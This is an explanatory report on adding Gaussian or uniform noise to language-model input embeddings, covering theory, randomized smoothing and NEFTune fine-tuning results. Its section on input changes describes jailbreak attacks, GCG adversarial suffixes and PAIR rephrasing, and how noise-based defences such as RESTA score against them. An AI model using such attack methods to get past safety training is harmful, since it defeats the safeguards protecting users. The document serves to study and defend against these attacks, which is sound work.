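# Embedding-space noise injection for robustness of language models

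## What is embedding noise?

Embedding-space noise injection is a technique for making language models less sensitive to the exact form of their input. A language model turns each piece of its input text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The technique adds a small random amount to every number in these lists before the rest of the model processes them. Engineers use it during training so that the model learns to work despite the noise. They also use it when a finished model answers, in the hope of disrupting inputs that an attacker has tuned character by character. This second use comes from randomized smoothing, a defence for classifiers with continuous inputs such as images. Randomized smoothing runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority or average answer.

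### From text to vectors

To process the prompt "Define revolution", a program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many tokenisers get this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry until the list reaches a set size. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "revolution" as an example. If the vocabulary has an entry for the whole word, the tokeniser returns a single token, although the same vocabulary could also spell the word as re, v, ol, ution, or as ten separate letters. If "Define" has an entry too, the prompt becomes two whole numbers, which are the positions of its two tokens in the list.

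The model then looks up each token in a table that stores one row of d numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists d = 4,096 for LLaMA-2-7B and 5,120 for the 13B version, so in the smaller model the prompt becomes two vectors of 4,096 numbers each. These vectors don't depend on context, so "revolution" has the same embedding in an essay on 1789 as in a description of a wheel. Each vector takes in information from the others only in the transformer blocks, the stacked layers that come afterwards.

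The noise enters between the lookup and the first block. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, write the model as two functions in sequence: E turns tokens into embeddings, and f, which is everything else, turns the embeddings into scores for the next token. Embedding noise leaves both functions alone and alters what passes between them:

e′ = e + z, with z ~ N(0, σ²I)

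Here e is the embedding of one token, and z is a vector of d random numbers, drawn separately for each token from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because the mean is zero, the noise is as likely to raise a coordinate as to lower it, and the average over many draws is the original embedding. The standard deviation is the noise level. About two thirds of the numbers in z lie between −σ and σ, and about 95% lie between −2σ and 2σ. The identity matrix I means that the coordinates vary independently and with the same spread, which makes the noise isotropic, or the same in every direction. With σ = 0.01, three neighboring coordinates of 0.020, −0.013 and 0.007 might become 0.024, −0.024 and 0.013.

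*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) proves that, among zero-mean noise distributions with the same total variance (dσ² for the noise above), isotropic noise gives the most variance to the least disturbed direction. The paper's own method, though, appends random vectors to the prompt instead of adding noise to the tokens already there. Isotropic noise suits someone who doesn't know which directions matter. Someone who thinks that an embedding's direction carries its meaning may prefer directional noise, such as noise that only lengthens or shortens the vector, which Hase and colleagues also test.

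### How large the noise is

The noise vector z is much longer than σ because it has thousands of coordinates. Its squared length is the sum of its d squared entries, each of which averages σ², so the squared length averages dσ² and the length is about σ√d. For σ = 0.01 and d = 4,096, the length is about 0.01 × 64 = 0.64. The standard deviation of the length is roughly σ/√2, here 0.007, so nearly every draw has a length between 0.62 and 0.66.

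Whether a noise length of 0.64 is large depends on the length of the embedding. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) uses embedding rows whose entries have a typical size of 0.02, so their length is 0.02√d, or about 0.905 at that model's width. Noise with σ = 0.01 would be half as long as such a row at any width, because both lengths are proportional to √d. Embeddings in other models have quite different scales. The three models below all have d = 768, where noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of 0.28. Luisto measured their embedding lengths.

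| Model | Mean embedding length | Noise at σ = 0.01, as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base, cased) | 1.29 | 22% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 3.96 | 7% |
| T5 (base) | 518 | 0.05% |

A σ value from one model is a very poor guide to noise in another unless it is given relative to the size of the embeddings. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) perturbs GPT-2's embeddings and avoids this problem by capping the perturbation at 5 to 10% of the mean embedding norm.

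Random noise as long as a token's embedding will rarely turn that token into another. In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between token embeddings in eight models and found that 94.8 to 99.9% of pairs are nearly at right angles (a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1). To get from one such embedding to another of equal length, a vector must move about 1.4 times its own length in one particular direction. Random noise is spread over all 4,096 dimensions, so its component towards any given token is typically only about 1/64 of its length. Among some 130,000 other tokens, the largest such component is about 4.44 times that size. The noise must therefore be about 64/4.44, or 14.4, times as long as the embedding before the noised vector points closer to another token than to the original. Jia and colleagues tested this on the embedding table of an 8-billion-parameter model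 and found that half the noised vectors pointed closer to another token once the noise reached 14.2 times the embedding's length.

That is a very loose upper limit, because the model computes with the whole vector, not just its nearest token. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang et al., 2023) reports that its training noise, which was uniform rather than Gaussian, never changed the nearest token in 5,200 sampled texts, yet fine-tuning with it changed the models' answers considerably.

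### Why vectors and not text

Some defences disturb the text directly, but text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Changing one letter of "revolution" gives "revolxtion", which is not in the tokeniser's vocabulary. With the vocabulary of the example, the tokeniser splits it into re, v, ol, x, t, i, o, n, so one embedding becomes eight, none of which need resemble the original. Tao, Friedland and Luyang Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect across five families of tokenisers. At a 10% corruption rate, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting an entire word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. For the same number of altered tokens, however, a word edit moved the model's representation about three times as far as a character edit did.

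A language model can lose accuracy even when the text stays the same. Steger and colleagues randomly varied how the same text was split into tokens, and a Llama model with about a billion parameters lost 29.8% of its accuracy. Their main test uses questions about the letters inside words, which is about the worst case for a change in tokenization. On ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost between one and five percentage points.

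An embedding can be moved by any distance, however small, without changing the number or order of the tokens. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) works in embedding space for this reason, since a small change to an embedding should leave the meaning of a passage mostly intact. This is not guaranteed, and it fails if the noise scale σ is large enough. Continuity also makes it easier to search for harmful inputs. As *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) explains, finding the worst string of m tokens to attach to a prompt is a combinatorial problem with exponentially many candidates, whereas a search over embeddings can follow the gradient inside a small ball around each one.

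Embedding noise has drawbacks. A noised embedding matches no entry in the vocabulary, so nobody can read the altered prompt and judge whether it still means the same thing. Adding the noise also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who sends text to a company's server does not have.

### When and where the noise enters

During training, an engineer adds fresh random noise each time the model processes an example, then adjusts the weights (the numbers the model has learned) to reduce the error in the output, so the weights adapt to the noise. The engineer can then remove the noise when the model is in use, as in NEFTune. In adversarial training, by contrast, an algorithm picks the perturbation that raises the model's loss the most. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* uses adversarial training, with ten steps of gradient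 search per example.

At inference time the weights stay fixed, so the model has only its existing tolerance to noise, and a single noisy run may just produce a worse answer. Defenders therefore tend to combine several runs. RESTA, a method by Hase and colleagues, chooses each of the first tokens of the answer by majority vote over ten noisy copies of the input. It adds noise only to the user's tokens because the attacker cannot change the system prompt or the chat template.

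Experiments by Steger and colleagues on a related kind of randomness, the random splitting of words, give some indication of how much it matters that the weights can adapt. Fine-tuning their smaller Llama on randomly split text kept its accuracy almost constant however finely they split the test questions. The larger Llama's weights were frozen, so they could only put randomly split examples in its prompt. This raised its accuracy on heavily split questions from 72.3% to 80.7%, still below the 86.4% it reached on questions split the normal way. Embedding noise might well behave similarly, but this is only an argument by analogy.

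Noise added at inference time can also be used to measure a model's behavior. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* adds Gaussian noise to every embedding of a question and its finished answer, then identifies the tokens whose probabilities change most as a sign of uncertain reasoning steps. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) raises the noise level σ from 0 to 0.25 and measures how much worse the model predicts text.

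Noise can also be added to other parts of a network, and results from one location do not necessarily apply to another. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise inside every layer, to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Each vector there already mixes information from the whole context, so the noise disturbs the model's intermediate results rather than its record of which token is at each position. Noise on the weights, which some reinforcement-learning systems use to encourage exploration, changes the function the model computes and leaves the input unchanged. In this report, "embedding noise" means noise on the input embeddings only.

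### The input changes, and how to score a defence

Some of the changes a model should withstand are accidental. Users make typos, scanning software reads "rn" as "m", and two people word the same question differently. Nobody chose these changes to cause harm, so the relevant measure is the average damage they do.

Other changes come from an attacker who searches for the worst case. In a synonym attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, for example, the attacker replaces words with near-synonyms until the label flips, though a human reader would notice no change of opinion. Against chat models, the attacker usually wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce content it was trained to refuse. One kind of jailbreak adds an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search, to the request. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient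 (GCG), looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with something like "Sure, this is", because a reply that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. The suffixes it finds are mostly improbable text. Another kind of jailbreak rephrases the request. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a second language model writes fluent prompts close in meaning to the original.

These changes affect the embeddings in quite different ways. A synonym swap replaces a few vectors and leaves the rest in place. A suffix adds new vectors without changing the original ones. Small noise around the original embeddings does not reach a rephrased request, which may share hardly any tokens with the original or have a different number of them, in which case there is no obvious distance between the two.

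The standard measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. In tests by Hase and colleagues, 94 of 100 ready-made GCG prompts worked on the undefended chat model Vicuna-13B, an ASR of 94%. The ASR depends on how success is judged. Hase and colleagues used another language model to label each reply "safe" or "unsafe" based on the reply alone. Gibberish counts as safe under this rule, so a defence could achieve a low ASR by damaging the model until it no longer gives coherent replies.

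For classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly under attack. If it labels 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly without an attack and 610 correctly after an attacker alters them, its accuracy is 92% and its robust accuracy is 61%.

Neither number is very informative without a measure of utility, which is how well the defended model handles ordinary, harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Hase and colleagues measure utility with AlpacaEval and IFEval. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model, and the score is how often it prefers the tested model's answers. IFEval consists of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word count. Undefended Vicuna-13B scores 61.5% on AlpacaEval and 47% on IFEval. *Understanding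 and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) likewise plots win rate together with ASR as it varies the size of its embedding perturbations, which shows how much utility is lost for each gain in robustness.

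## Why would random noise make a model rely less on input details?

If a small change in an embedding sharply changes a model's answer, adding noise to the embeddings makes the training error large. Training reduces this error by shifting the weights towards values at which the answer changes less. A short calculation expresses this effect as a formula. It also shows the drawback of adding noise and why noise helps much less against an attacker than against random changes.

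### Noise acts as a penalty on curvature

Let L(x) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, for an input x. In a language model, x consists of the embeddings of all the tokens laid end to end, so it has n coordinates, d for each token. Now add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

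The vector g is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each coordinate. The matrix H, also written ∇²L, is the Hessian. It holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the input moves.

Training averages over many draws of ε. The term gᵀε averages to zero because the noise has mean zero: for every draw that raises the loss along the slope, the mirror-image draw is equally likely and lowers it by the same amount. In the last term, the products of two different coordinates also average to zero, since the coordinates are independent, while the square of each coordinate averages σ². Only the diagonal of H remains, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

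E[L(x + ε)] ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2)·tr(∇²L)

If the loss is L(x) = x², its value at x = 3 is 9. Adding noise of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability changes the loss to 9.61 or 8.41, which averages 9.01. The effects of the slope cancel, and the extra 0.01 is σ²/2 times the second derivative, where σ = 0.1 and the second derivative is 2. If the loss were a straight line, the noise would add nothing on average.

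Training with noise is therefore roughly the same as training on clean inputs with an added penalty on curvature. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a language model in which only some tokens receive noise, so the trace covers only those tokens' embeddings.

The formula depends on the noise only through its variance σ², so uniform noise should work as well as Gaussian noise of equal variance. *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning* (Yadav, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on four datasets. The average AlpacaEval score was 72.8% with NEFTune's uniform noise, 72.5% with matched Gaussian noise and 57.7% with no noise. These results fit the formula but are weak evidence for it, because the sum of thousands of small independent disturbances is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each one. The two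 kinds of noise would therefore probably perform alike even at sizes where the expansion fails.

### Bishop's result and its conditions

A penalty on the curvature of the loss is awkward to interpret, since a loss that bends upwards in one direction can bend downwards in another, and the trace adds the two. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, found a simpler form. For the squared error ½(f(x) − t)², where f(x) is the network's output and t is the target, the second derivative along coordinate i is

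(∂f/∂xᵢ)² + (f(x) − t)·∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The squared slope of the output can never be negative. The other part can have either sign, but it drops out at the minimum of the error. There the network's output equals the average target for each input, apart from a correction of order σ², so f(x) − t averages almost zero. What remains of the penalty is

(σ²/2)·Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Tikhonov regularisation adds to the error a penalty on the squared derivatives of the fitted function. This favours functions whose output changes slowly with the input. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) similarly concludes that adding noise to every layer of a network penalises functions that oscillate quickly.

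Bishop's equivalence requires small noise with mean zero, equal variance in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. It also requires a large dataset and a network flexible enough to match the average target everywhere. The equivalence concerns the minimum of the error, but fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes over a modest dataset, well before reaching that minimum.

Language models also use a different loss, cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For a choice between two classes, Bishop obtains the same penalty divided by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. In terms of the raw score s that the network converts into p, the penalty is p(1 − p)·(∂s/∂xᵢ)². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the penalty nearly vanishes on examples where the model is already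 confident. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), the curvature term drops out under cross-entropy when the model is close to linear in the directions of the noise or when its prediction is close to correct. The approximation therefore improves late in training, while the penalty shrinks.

Some noise helps even though it is far too large for this analysis to apply. In *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an image model to find defects such as air bubbles in scans of tissue slides. They fed random noise into the model's embedding input during fine-tuning, and the gap between the scores of clean and defective patches rose from 1.34 to between 1.71 and 1.82 standard deviations. The gain was equally large when they halved, doubled or quadrupled the noise. The theoretical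 penalty grows 64-fold over that range, so it can't explain the size of the benefit, though it may explain why the noise helped rather than hurt. Although this was not a language model, the experiment is a good reason not to use the formula to choose σ.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier must predict a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from two numerical features. Feature a equals 0.1y, so its sign is always correct but its magnitude is small. Feature b equals y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, so it is typically about ten times larger but occasionally has the wrong sign. This noise is part of the data and is separate from any noise added during training. The classifier computes f = w₁a + w₂b and predicts the sign of f. Training minimises the squared error (f − y)².

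Without training noise, the best weights are (10, 0), which give f = y exactly. But the weight of 10 also magnifies any disturbance to feature a. Moving a from 0.1 to just below zero, a shift of about 0.1, flips the answer.

Now add training noise with σ = 0.2 to both features. The expansion is exact here because the loss is quadratic, and training minimises the clean error plus σ²(w₁² + w₂²). The old weights would incur a penalty of 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is enormous next to labels of size 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

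0.05w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 0.10

0.10w₁ + 1.29w₂ = 1.00

Here, 0.05 is the average of a² (0.01) plus σ², and 1.29 is the average of b² (1.25) plus σ². The solution is about (0.53, 0.73), with a total error of 0.21.

For a typical input, with b = y, the output now has size 0.79. Shifting the input by one unit changes the output by at most 0.91, the length of the weight vector, so an attacker needs a shift of at least 0.79/0.91, or about 0.87, to flip the answer. But the classifier now depends mostly on the unreliable feature, so it errs when the noise in b exceeds 1.07 in the wrong direction, which happens for 1.6% of inputs.

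| Training noise σ | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Shift that flips a typical input | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.05 | (4.46, 0.44) | 0.20 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | (1.71, 0.66) | 0.45 | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | (0.53, 0.73) | 0.87 | 98.4% |

If an attacker can shift every input by 0.5, robust accuracy is zero for the weights trained without noise and about 82% for those trained with σ = 0.2. This gain is well worth the loss of 1.6 points of clean accuracy.

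Noise favours signals that are large relative to σ, whether or not they are meaningful. Feature a predicted the label perfectly, but it was so small that the training noise almost removed it. If a were a grammatical cue that determines a sentence's meaning, and b were the general tone of its vocabulary, noise would make the classifier rely more on tone.

Relying less on small input details can help when those details are irrelevant. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an irrelevant pattern to a few training images of one class. Networks learned to associate some patterns with the class from as few as one to three examples among 50,000 or more. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images weakened the association.

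Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show the opposite outcome in *Trapped by simplicity*. They trained small transformers on strings of bits, flipping some input bits at random but keeping the original string's label, and then tested them on clean strings. The transformers learned the true rule when it was parity (whether the number of ones is odd) or a majority vote over an odd number of bits. They typically failed to learn randomly chosen rules that depended on only a few bits, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. The best rule for noisy strings was usually simpler than the true one, and transformers are already biased toward simple rules. Bit flips are much cruder than small Gaussian noise, but the failure has the same cause as in the two-feature example.

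In one case, a model's output still depended on the noise after training with it. Xu and colleagues paired each training prompt with several different correct answers and added noise to a few special tokens during both training and inference. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.0 out of 100 for story quality on one benchmark, and 45.4 when they switched the noise off at inference. They conclude that the model had learned to use the noise to select among possible answers. The training loss does not favor this, because they drew the noise independently of the answer, and the expected loss is then lowest for a model that ignores the noise. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model was never trained on those tokens without noise.

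### Random noise and worst-case changes

The expansion describes the average effect of random changes, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately. To first order, a change δ in the input changes the loss by gᵀδ, where g is the gradient of the loss. For Gaussian noise, this has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖. The noise vector has length about σ√n, but nearly all of it lies in directions that don't affect the loss to first order. An attacker can point a change of the same length along the gradient and raise the loss by about σ√n‖g‖.

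The ratio between the two is √n, which is 64 for one token with d = 4,096 and about 450 for an attacker who controls the embeddings of 50 tokens. This problem is hard to see in the two-feature example because the ratio there is only √2.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a result of this kind for whole decisions. If the boundary between two classes is flat or only slightly curved, a change to a d-dimensional input in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that flips the answer. For an attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor is √(d/m), so restricting the attacker to 1% of the dimensions makes the necessary change only ten times longer.

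Noise training still gives some protection against attacks, since a smaller gradient reduces the harm from both random and deliberate changes. But noise of level σ protects against deliberate shifts of at most a few σ, not against shifts as long as the noise vector. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact relation for a linear model. If the model errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an input, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee for randomized smoothing has a similar form. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noise vector for an image with 3,072 numbers has length 5.54, more than 20 times as far. For a single 4,096-dimensional token with σ = 0.01 and the same error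 rate, the nearest error is 0.023 away and the noise vector has length 0.64.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested noise training on images of handwritten digits. Their attack moved every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raised the loss, and an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. After training with random shifts of the same size, plus or minus 0.25 per pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%. With uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25, it was 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the nearest error somewhat further away in image classifiers, though less than adversarial training did. The two results are compatible because the digit attack had a Euclidean length of 0.25 × √784 = 7, far beyond the few σ that noise training could be expected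 to cover.

The factor of 64 applies to an attacker who can set embeddings directly. An attacker who can only type text must choose tokens from the vocabulary, and none of their embeddings is likely to lie along the gradient. If the embeddings point in directions unrelated to the gradient, then by the same arithmetic as for nearest tokens, the best of 130,000 replacements for one token would change the loss about 4.4 times as much as a typical random replacement. Over a suffix of 20 tokens, the attacker's gains add up while random changes partly cancel, so the ratio rises to about 4.4 × √20, or 20. This estimate is rough because swapping a token moves its embedding so far that the original gradient predicts the change in loss poorly.

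Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared such replacements in practice. At randomly chosen positions in a text, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens, tried each one and kept whichever raised the loss most. In all six GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, this did more damage than random tokens at the same positions. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones still raised the loss of the smallest GPT-2 from 3.9 to 8.6.

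Random changes that keep the meaning of a prompt can also do substantial harm. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) attributes this to the models' internal features effectively occupying only four or five dimensions in each task. If a rewording moves the features mainly within those dimensions, √n is about 2 and random changes are mostly no longer safe in the way they were supposed to be. Isotropic noise on the embeddings, however, spreads over all the input dimensions, so it may disturb a model less than the everyday rewordings it is meant to prepare the model for.

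### Noise stability in transformers

Curvature at a point describes only the effect of small noise. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses a measure that also works for large noise. They draw an input X with standard normal coordinates and mix it with an independent draw Z to get Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where ρ between 0 and 1 sets how much of X remains in Y. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)·f(Y). It is close to its maximum, the average of f(X)², when the noise hardly changes the output.

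A very stable function is provably close to a polynomial of low degree, so it cannot depend much on complicated combinations of many inputs. For example, if the stability at ρ = 0.9 is 95% of its maximum, terms of degree three or higher can account for at most about 18% of the function's weight (the sum of its squared coefficients).

The exact results for parts of a transformer cover one layer at a time. For ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the stability is

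(1/2π)·(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))

This equals 0.5 for identical inputs and about 0.455 at ρ = 0.9. For a single attention layer, the results hold in the limit of very wide embeddings. They depend on the product of the query and key matrices, which determines where each token attends. If the product is the identity matrix, each token attends only to itself, and the stability is proportional to ρ. If the product is random, as in an untrained layer, each token attends to one arbitrary token, and the stability is proportional to both ρ and the probability that the noise leaves that choice unchanged. Noise can thus do harm by redirecting attention as well as by distorting the layer's input.

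These theorems leave out the residual connections, layer normalisation and attention masks of real transformers. For deeper networks, Haris and colleagues give an approximate recurrence, along with upper and lower bounds whose tightness is unknown. The recurrence predicts that some stability survives any number of transformer layers, but in their simulations the stability decayed to zero when the layers shrank their inputs even slightly. Nobody can yet calculate from this theory how much embedding noise a full language model will tolerate.

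Haris and colleagues also built a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that rewards stable outputs. It replaces each token with a random one with probability (1 − ρ)/2, runs the model on both versions of the text and rewards agreement between the two outputs. This differs from adding Gaussian noise to embeddings. With the regulariser, a small transformer learning addition modulo 113 generalised after about 3,300 training iterations instead of 4,500. On next-word prediction, a four-layer model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, though with a vocabulary of only 500 words and 1,000 training examples. These results show faster training, but the experiments did not test the models against attacks.

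The regulariser also sped up learning on sparse parity by about 35%. This is surprising because the regulariser rewards stability, while the model has to become more sensitive to its input to solve this task. The answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd, so changing any one of those bits reverses it, and the correct function has a stability of only ρᵏ. When Haris and colleagues trained a transformer on the task without the regulariser, its stability started high and fell towards that value, and the fall began well before the model's error on new examples dropped.

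## What does noise during fine-tuning achieve?

A language model first trains on a huge amount of general text, and then, in instruction fine-tuning, on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. The model can easily overfit this small set, learning the phrasing, format and length of those particular answers along with the general skill of following instructions. In 2023, Jain and colleagues proposed embedding noise to reduce this overfitting and called the method NEFTune (Noisy Embedding Instruction Fine-Tuning). It raised scores for conversational quality by a wide margin, but there is much less evidence that it helps a model withstand typos, rewordings or attacks.

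### The NEFTune algorithm

Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of requests with their answers and look up the token embeddings. A text of L tokens gives L × d numbers.
2. For each of these numbers, draw a random number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely.
3. Multiply every random number by α/√(Ld), where α is the noise scale that the engineer has chosen.
4. Add the results to the embeddings.
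5. Run the rest of the model on the noised embeddings, compute the loss against the correct answer and update the weights.

For a text of 100 tokens in a model with d = 4,096, √(Ld) is 640. With α = 5, no coordinate moves by more than 5/640, or about 0.008. Dividing by √(Ld) keeps the Euclidean norm of the noise over the whole text at about α/√3, regardless of the text's length. The finished model runs without noise.

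Jain and colleagues worked mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters and trained them for three passes over each dataset. They tried α = 5, 10 and 15 and reported whichever scored best on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark they used to compare the models. This favours NEFTune, since ordinary fine-tuning was tried only once, but the bias is small. On the Alpaca dataset, the three noise scales scored between 61.2% and 62.6%, against 48.3% without noise, with ChatGPT as the judge.

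### Better conversation, unchanged knowledge

The AlpacaEval scores here are win rates against Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Adding noise while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca raised its win rate from 29.79% to 64.69%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Alpaca consists of simple requests with answers written by Text-Davinci-003. The other three datasets were Evol-Instruct, with more complex requests derived from Alpaca; ShareGPT, with real ChatGPT conversations; and OpenPlatypus, which concentrates on science and logic.

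| Fine-tuning dataset | Win rate without noise | Win rate with NEFTune | Answer length without noise (characters) | Answer length with NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The well-known 35-point gain is an outlier. Gains on the other datasets were between 7.5 and 9.3 points. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the same Alpaca models, the gain shrank to 14 points, and on ShareGPT it almost disappeared (63.5% to 64.2%). Scores rose in every case, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

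Noise also helped larger models and models already trained on human feedback. Adding noise while fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on Evol-Instruct raised its score from 75.0% to 88.8%. LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained extensively on human feedback, scored 71.4% as released, 74.4% after further fine-tuning on Evol-Instruct and 81.7% when that fine-tuning included noise. Gains were mostly smaller with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model's weights and training only small added matrices. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the best of the three noise scales added two points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the number of passes over the data may matter, since the QLoRA runs made only one. This would fit the idea that NEFTune works by reducing overfitting, because a model that sees each example once has less chance to overfit.

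NEFTune barely changed scores on multiple-choice tests. In Yadav's figures for LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, accuracy on MMLU, which covers exam questions from many subjects, went from 47.9% to 47.7%. Accuracy went from 56.4% to 56.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 80.0% to 80.1% on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the sensible continuation of a passage. The largest changes came from fine-tuning on OpenPlatypus, where NEFTune added 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.2 on ARC. The length and style of a written answer don't affect these scores, so NEFTune seems to change the way a model answers much more than its knowledge.

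Jain and colleagues ran a test that rules out longer embeddings as the main way training makes the noise harmless. Lengthening the embeddings could make the noise small by comparison without making the rest of the network more tolerant of it. But when they froze the embedding table during fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model still scored 61.1% with ChatGPT as the judge, against 62.6% when all the weights could change. When they froze the attention blocks instead, the score was 22.2%, the same as for a model with no fine-tuning.

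### Less dependence on the wording of the training answers

Jain and colleagues propose that noise stops the model from fitting the formatting, exact wording and length of the fine-tuning data, so it keeps more of the original model's knowledge and behaviour. They support this with measurements on LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca.

With the noise switched off, the NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on the Alpaca training data than the model fine-tuned without noise, so it had fitted the answers less closely. Its loss was slightly lower on Evol-Instruct, which neither model had trained on. The lower loss on Evol-Instruct suggests less overfitting, though the difference was small and Evol-Instruct is itself derived from Alpaca. The higher training loss alone would prove little, since almost any constraint on training raises it.

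The researchers then gave the NEFTune model and the ordinary model the training prompts and compared their replies with the answers in the dataset. They used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words. The NEFTune model scored much lower on both, so it reproduced less of the training text. Some of this difference may be due to length. Alpaca's answers average 270 characters, and the NEFTune model's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were almost three times as long as the ordinary model's. A long reply overlaps less with a short reference even if it contains the same sentence. The loss measurements don't have this problem, because they use fixed answers.

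These results concern only the wording of the *answers* that the model learned from. A model that no longer recites its training answers may still respond quite differently when a user rewords a question, which none of these measurements tested.

### Do the judges just prefer longer answers?

Both human and machine judges tend to prefer longer answers, and NEFTune makes answers longer on all four datasets. The extra text was not simply repetition, since at equal length the share of repeated two-word sequences was nearly the same with and without noise (1.7% and 1.5% for Alpaca). But an answer can be long-winded without repeating itself, so Jain and colleagues also tried to get longer answers from a LLaMA-1 model fine-tuned without noise, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

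| Version of the Alpaca-tuned model | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 32.4% | 375 |
| No noise, with a request for a comprehensive answer | 42.1% | 495 |
| No noise, with a request for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0% | 621 |
| No noise, prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.6% | 1,111 |
| NEFTune | 62.0% | 1,058 |

Asking for a long and comprehensive answer, which needs no training, recovered more than half of NEFTune's gain. The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret because the prompted answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Only the model that could not stop early matched NEFTune's length. It is a poor control because forcing a model to continue after it would have ended its answer is likely to produce bad text, which a judge would mark down whatever its length.

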